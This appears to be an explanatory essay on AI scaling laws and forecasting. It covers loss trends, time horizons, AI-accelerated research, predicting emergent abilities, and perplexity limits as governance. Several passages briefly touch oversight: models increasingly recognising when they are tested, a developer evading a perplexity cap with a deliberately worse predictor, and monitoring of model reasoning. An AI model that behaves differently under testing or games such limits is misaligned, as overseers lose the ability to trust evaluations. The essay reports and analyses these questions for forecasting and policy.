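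The research firm SemiAnalysis had a different explanation, reporting that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its outputs. A company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to one that is much cheaper to run has little reason to sell the large one. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet.

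The two accounts are compatible, since a model can reach exactly the loss its developers forecast and still disappoint them.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August, and Epoch AI estimated that it had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so comparing the two can't show whether more training compute helps. OpenAI's choice suggests that it expected a better return from improving a smaller model than from enlarging GPT-4.5.

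### Thirteen base models

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that reports the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the losses on a sample of its internal code that it had kept out of training. Microsoft later tested one of its models on the same sample.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
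| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| The OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the series as support for his argument from the year before that pretraining was still improving but had become too boring to attract attention.

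The loss fell unevenly over the period covered by the first of METR's two lines. It dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the line falls in three years, and then barely changed. The blogger Zvi points out that GPT-5.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4, had almost the same loss. GPT-4 came out at most 15 months after GPT-3.5, so the loss was falling by at least 0.06 a year then. The pace in 2026 is at most two and a half times that rate. The acceleration looks so dramatic partly because it followed a plateau.

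### Could the bend be an artefact?

According to Zvi, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the losses. Zvi doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out data. The sample size is probably not the main problem, because every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult passage would have raised all their losses.

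OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is a more serious concern, because it is unclear whether the chart corrects for it. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens gives a higher loss even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a newer tokenizer divides the file into 950 tokens, an equally good model will have an average loss of about 0.96. An uncorrected change would have made the plateau between 2023 and 2025 look flatter by hiding real progress. It wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

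Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead, which would allow comparisons between companies. Microsoft didn't need to do this for MAI-2 Base because that model uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Its loss of 0.819 was close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The series also covers only code. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability. Later models could have a milder version of the same problem, since adding more code to the training data will lower a model's loss on code even if the model gets no better at anything else.

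Another company's results add a little evidence. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, published Anthropic's pretraining losses. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that these losses also fall over time, so the improvement is not peculiar to OpenAI.

### Did the loss fall as far as it should have?

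The scaling law relates loss to compute, but OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The law also requires a value for the irreducible loss, which Pachocki says nobody knows for this code.

A rough calculation shows how much these gaps matter. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power of −0.178. The table applies that exponent to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, with three guesses at the floor:

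| Assumed irreducible loss | Cut in reducible loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 37% | 13 times as much |
| 0.6 | 48% | 41 times as much |

The exponent comes from web text, so the figures are only illustrative. Any of the three increases would be plausible over more than three years of heavy investment. OpenAI's losses are therefore consistent with the scaling law, but this is a weak test because many other results would have been consistent with it too.

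Better methods can also lower loss. A method that reaches a given loss with a third of the compute lowers loss as much as tripling the compute would. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the combined effect of more compute and more efficient methods. A 13-fold increase in effective compute could come from 13 times as much hardware time, or from about 3.6 times as much hardware time with methods 3.6 times as efficient.

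Pachocki attributes the drop in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller version of this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used compute it already had.

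gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat. It fits the dates well. It would also mean that the plateau was a period when OpenAI wasn't scaling up successfully, and not one when greater scale had stopped helping. But a backlog can only be cleared once, so the pace of 2026 would be a poor guide to 2027.

### Abilities rose while the loss stood still

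METR's time horizons give a very different picture of the same years. METR times people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
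|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the time horizon grew about 90-fold while the loss of the base models hardly changed. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. This was possible because, as Pachocki acknowledges in an essay, writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower the base model's loss. A forecaster in 2023 who knew only OpenAI's future losses would have expected very little progress over the next two and a half years.

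A model can also have a high loss and still be very capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data that wasn't used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration,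 but the fourth, the WeirdML V2 benchmark, did not.

Agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that none of them has a natural unit. If your chance of beating a friend on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, a standard statistical model would treat these as two equal steps, but you didn't necessarily learn the same amount of mathematics each time. The post also points out that people design benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. The index and the time horizons might therefore agree because they share a distortion.

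### What a time horizon leaves out

The longest horizon estimates are the least certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. By November, METR's researchers were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that this measurement problem was growing.

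Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program marks all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few have resource limits or severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin also criticises METR for basing the human times on a small and biased sample. METR had already disclosed most of the differences between its tasks and real ones. Because of these differences, a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do 12 hours of an engineer's work, but the horizons could still show how quickly models are improving at tasks of this kind.

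Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main weakness is the 50% success rate, which he considers far too low a standard. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%. If METR's type of curve passes through both points, the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task, and the horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen, though the 95% and 99% horizons are extrapolations that METR has few ways to check.

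Marcus also thinks that much of the recent progress came from the software around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check their work. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, also depend heavily on such software. When a new model is released with new software, a higher score doesn't show how much the model itself has improved, let alone how much of the improvement came from scale.

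### How much of the progress came from scale?

Some of the acceleration since 2024 may be due to scaling a different stage of training. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong post, suggests that horizons grew faster because compute for reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with compute for pretraining, a temporary boost like the one Ord described. Overall, this would bring the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

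Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, the saving in compute from better methods, vary widely. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that training time on the same hardware fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain from 82 improvements that averaged about 4% each. By contrast, small experiments by Patel and Han imply that six years of better data and model recipes together had the same effect as using roughly 44 times the compute.

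The speedrun improved much faster, perhaps because its target never changes and participants can tune every detail to one small model and one type of hardware, which a company training a new kind of model at the largest scale can't do. Both results show that better methods can matter as much as large increases in compute, but neither gives a reliable figure for the leading models.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

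AI systems may now be contributing to those better methods. In autumn 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR did not attribute the change to faster growth in training compute. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, progress without the extra AI help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

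The measure of improvement was Anthropic's own capability index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this index gives more weight to programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, which depends more on mathematics at the upper end. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from an earlier figure of about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders have offered several other readings of the same trend:

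- nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, compares the companies separately on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first change, since agents were still too weak, so the second may also be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.
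- dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well.
- The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

Readers can't tell from the published evidence which of these is right, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. METR's judgement is worth taking seriously because its researchers saw much more than their critics did and hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. But it is still a judgement about causes, based on one company's record over about a year.

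AI agents looked less capable at research in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun. Starting from a version that volunteers had improved 78 times, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. METR estimates that human contributors would need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. But the agents worked alone on a heavily optimised problem, whereas Anthropic's researchers can use AI where it helps them most, and they also had stronger models.

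### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons with success rates that OpenAI and Google have published from their own use of AI, for tasks of different lengths. At 80% success, Google's models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes. Naam gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the company's figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible.

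For comparison, he estimated the 80% time horizons that the benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has tested, this horizon doubles with each increase of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The resulting estimates are between 6 and 9 hours, which is 41 times the real figure for Google and 33 times the real figure for OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from how METR and the companies measure time. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knew the project could be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures reflect expert speed, that could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four. The rest would be expected if real work has unclear goals and depends on other people's code.

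The rate of growth matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work doubled every four months, it would reach the level benchmarks now suggest in 20 months. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more slowly than such extrapolation predicts, so the gap widened. These data cover only four months, and researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

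## Can anyone say in advance which new abilities will appear?

Forecasting a benchmark score or a time horizon requires an existing test, so an ability that nobody has thought to test for has no score to extrapolate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "predictability" for both whether a system will handle one request correctly and where the whole field will be in several years. In both cases, the forecaster must first choose an outcome to measure.

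Researchers have made some progress on the intermediate problem of predicting when a larger model will start to succeed on an existing test where every current model does no better than guessing. Ordinary scores don't help with this, so researchers look for progress that those scores don't show.

### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

Training weak models on the task itself can reveal hidden progress. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in a prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models could beat chance.

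For each amount of fine-tuning data, they described accuracy as flat at first and then rising in a straight line:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. They then fitted a curve for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Extending this curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

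The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models. They fitted the curve to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or very near chance, and checked it against the models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in units of loss. They also withheld the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed:

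| Task | Compute at the true threshold, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are acceptable English | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The researchers also applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 and APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems. They forecast that scores would start to rise once the loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters. By the same estimate, an error of 0.1 in the loss could mean misjudging the necessary size by a factor of two or three. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model that large, so nobody can check the forecast.

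A fourfold lead is much shorter than the 1,000-fold gap in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability, but OpenAI used problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. Fine-tuning also needs training examples, so someone must have already defined the ability and collected data on it. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that needs less compute, in which researchers track simpler tasks whose scores correlate with later success on the hard one.

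### Counting very rare successes

A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues measured such low rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using a method called PassUntil. They generated answers to a question until one or two passed, then divided the number of passes by the number of attempts. If the second passing answer came on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate would be 0.005%. They stopped after about 100,000 attempts if too few answers had passed.

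They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to forecast the success rate, P, of the largest. Their formula was

P = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is model size. It closely resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates, with model size in place of compute. The researchers fitted a curve to each question separately, using the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that small models never solved:

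| Task | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first family of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second family | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie, naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first forecast was almost exact, but that was probably partly luck, since the same method overestimated performance on Emoji Movie by 19%. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

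Some tasks didn't follow the formula at all. On five of eight tasks that required models to learn unusual patterns from examples, improvement sped up as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even after 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a problem, and that one of them may improve much faster than the others. An invented example shows why this would defeat a forecast:

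| Relative model size | Success rate of mechanism A | Success rate of mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 15% |
| 32 | 7.3% | 39% |

Both mechanisms follow the formula exactly. But a forecaster with only the three smallest models would see mostly mechanism A and predict about 7% for the largest model, when the true figure was at least 39%. A two-mechanism curve fitted the results better than the simple formula, though more flexible curves usually do. The researchers acknowledge they haven't confirmed that the mechanisms exist.

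PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses swamp any early progress.

### From a thousand questions to a hundred thousand

A similar calculation can help a developer whose model is already finished. Users will ask far more questions than testers did, and some may trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability, however small, that each test question would produce the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions to a larger set.

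Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 500 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 22,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from 20 to 10. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have about a 1 in 150 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1 in 12 chance.

The researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. For requests to misuse the model, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is precise enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but not to determine how often it will happen. The method assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as testers, and it does not predict how a larger model will behave. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the related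 problem of estimating the probability of one particular rare output.

### Warning signs during training

A model that can't yet solve a problem may also show partial progress by predicting the crucial step in an expert's solution when given the earlier ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes measuring, token by token, how well a model predicts such a solution. Measures of this kind forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute with about half the error of other methods.

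Researchers can look inside a model for an early sign that it will learn to continue repeated sequences. The components that do this, called induction heads, rely on another attention head that attends to the previous token. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports on 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The ability to continue sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head typically formed 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would gain the ability. The training loss predicted the order equally well, but gave only about 50 steps' warning.

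Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new models. In 19 of 20 models across two new set-ups, the ability appeared within the 300-step window the rule predicted. The rule did not predict the ability in any of the six comparison models that couldn't acquire it.

However, in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the warning appeared in all ten models that could never develop induction. Also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. Changing the learning rate or the amount of data per training step changed the time between the warning and the ability's appearance more than twofold. The warning still came after about 84% of the time the ability took to appear, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio.

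This is unusually careful forecasting, but the models had only two layers, and researchers already knew what to look for. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and reports that the timing didn't depend on model size. Nobody has found a comparable precursor for an ability such as proving new theorems. Zhao and colleagues also found that models of the same size can differ in whether they acquire an ability, depending on the random seed, so a forecast based on size alone can give only a probability.

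### How people's forecasts have turned out

Human forecasters can use information that no curve includes, such as a company's plans or a promising new method. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict the best scores that would be reached on four benchmarks by June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, the set of exams on which Gopher had made its large gain.

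| Benchmark | Average forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters greatly underestimated language models' progress on MATH and somewhat underestimated it on MMLU. They slightly overestimated progress in robustness, which was measured by testing whether small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool a model.

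Like the MATH forecast, a more recent expert forecast was too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14%, and the reported score was 33%.

Forecasts about jobs and products have often erred the other way. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and said people should stop training them. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists, whose job involves more than reading scans, long after the five years had passed.

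These cases are too few to establish a general rate of error, and the benchmark forecasts were for the best score any developer would reach, which can jump when one team finds a better method. Still, the cases give reason to doubt both cautious extrapolations of test scores and confident predictions of what those scores will mean in practice. None of them tests whether people can name an ability before anyone has started measuring it.

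### Mathematics at a loss of 0.76

OpenAI's results in mathematics show that even a well-measured loss can be a poor guide to what a model will do. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's essay that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began to get important results one after another. He says nobody could have been sure beforehand that such abilities would appear at those particular losses.

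OpenAI was already testing for this ability, so it wasn't a complete surprise like the uses of GPT-3 that players found through AI Dungeon. The company knew what success would look like and was tracking the loss, but didn't know when success would come. It would have been more convincing to predict, before the model existed, that the model would start solving open problems at a loss of around 0.76. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which losses.

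The lower loss may not have caused the whole jump, either. Zvi points out that many things improve over time, so a correlation between loss and mathematical success doesn't show how much one contributed to the other. A model's performance on open problems also depends on its post-training and on how long it can work. Sampling older models many times might have revealed some early progress, but it would have taken a lot of compute, and making 100,000 attempts is impractical when a proof takes days to produce.

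Pachocki thinks a similar jump could happen in AI research itself, perhaps as soon as 2027. He also expects transformative abilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the pace METR measured for 2026, a developer would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. The forecast would be easier to assess if it named an ability, since almost any impressive result could be called transformative afterwards.

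### Compute thresholds and repeated tests

Governments can't tell which models will be dangerous, so some have used training compute to decide which ones need more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 32 times GPT-3's training compute and a quarter of what Meta used to pretrain the largest Llama 3. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

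A compute threshold is practical because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But the same ability needs less compute as methods improve. If the requirement fell to a third each year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A threshold on training compute also doesn't account for gains from longer reasoning at answer time. The EU can revise its threshold and add models that fall below it, but this helps only if officials recognise the risk in time.

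Developers have tried to catch new abilities by testing models repeatedly as they grow. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's first preparedness framework called for them after every twofold increase. Both companies have since revised these policies. At best, the fine-tuning method can predict an ability about a fourfold increase in compute ahead, which would cover one of Anthropic's original intervals, but at worst it falls just short of OpenAI's twofold interval.

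Frequent testing reduces the time that a new ability can go unnoticed, but only if the tests cover that ability. Post-training can change a model a great deal with little extra compute, so tests scheduled by compute may miss the change. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make a good result less reassuring.

A developer can sometimes act safely without a full list of a model's abilities. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. If one system's failures depend mainly on how winding the road is, its owner can keep it on straight roads. Another system, whose failures follow no clear pattern, is much harder to use safely. Restricting use in this way suits a product with a narrow purpose better than a general chatbot, whose users choose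 what to ask.

### A shared limit on perplexity

Because nobody knows which ability will come next, Pachocki's proposed limits would apply to perplexity and other measurements that developers can track. He wants leading developers to agree not to cross these limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

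Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute. A METR employee known as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, makes this point in comments that Zvi reproduces. Ajeya Cotra of METR also supports publishing perplexity and considers it a natural measure for setting limits.

Pachocki himself objects that companies use different data, that perplexity doesn't correspond to a useful task, and that it misses the gains from reasoning after pretraining. It is also hard to tell how large a step a limit represents, because the irreducible loss is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes 17% of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss is 0.3, but half if it is 0.6.

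Other evidence suggests that comparisons between companies would be particularly weak. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* compared 18 reasoning models from six families on hard benchmarks. Ranking them by loss on ordinary web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with their actual ranking, compared with 0.81 for the measures based on expert solutions. A fixed body of text and a correction for different tokenizers would make the numbers comparable, but models with equal loss could still differ in ability. Zvi argues that changes within each company's own series matter most at first, and tracking those changes is a more realistic use of the measure.

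A developer could also evade a limit by making a model worse at predicting the test text without making it less capable, like the imaginary model that never writes the letter Z. Outside checks would have to cover the model's abilities as well as its loss. A company that stopped at the limit could also fall behind one that didn't, and the Hindustan Times questions whether rivals and developers of open models would accept a shared cap at all.

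In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues recommended less demanding measures: outside oversight, monitoring of deployed systems, red teaming and eventual regulation, but no limit on how far developers could train a model. They saw predictable loss mainly as a reason companies would keep investing, whereas Pachocki would use it to decide when companies should stop.

The laws and repeated tests put part of the 2022 advice into practice. Fine-tuning, heavy sampling and the study of induction heads also partly answer Ganguli and colleagues' question about leading indicators, at least for abilities already named. Their request for tools that search for unknown abilities is harder to meet. A tool could try thousands of unusual prompts, but someone would still have to recognise an unfamiliar ability in the answers.
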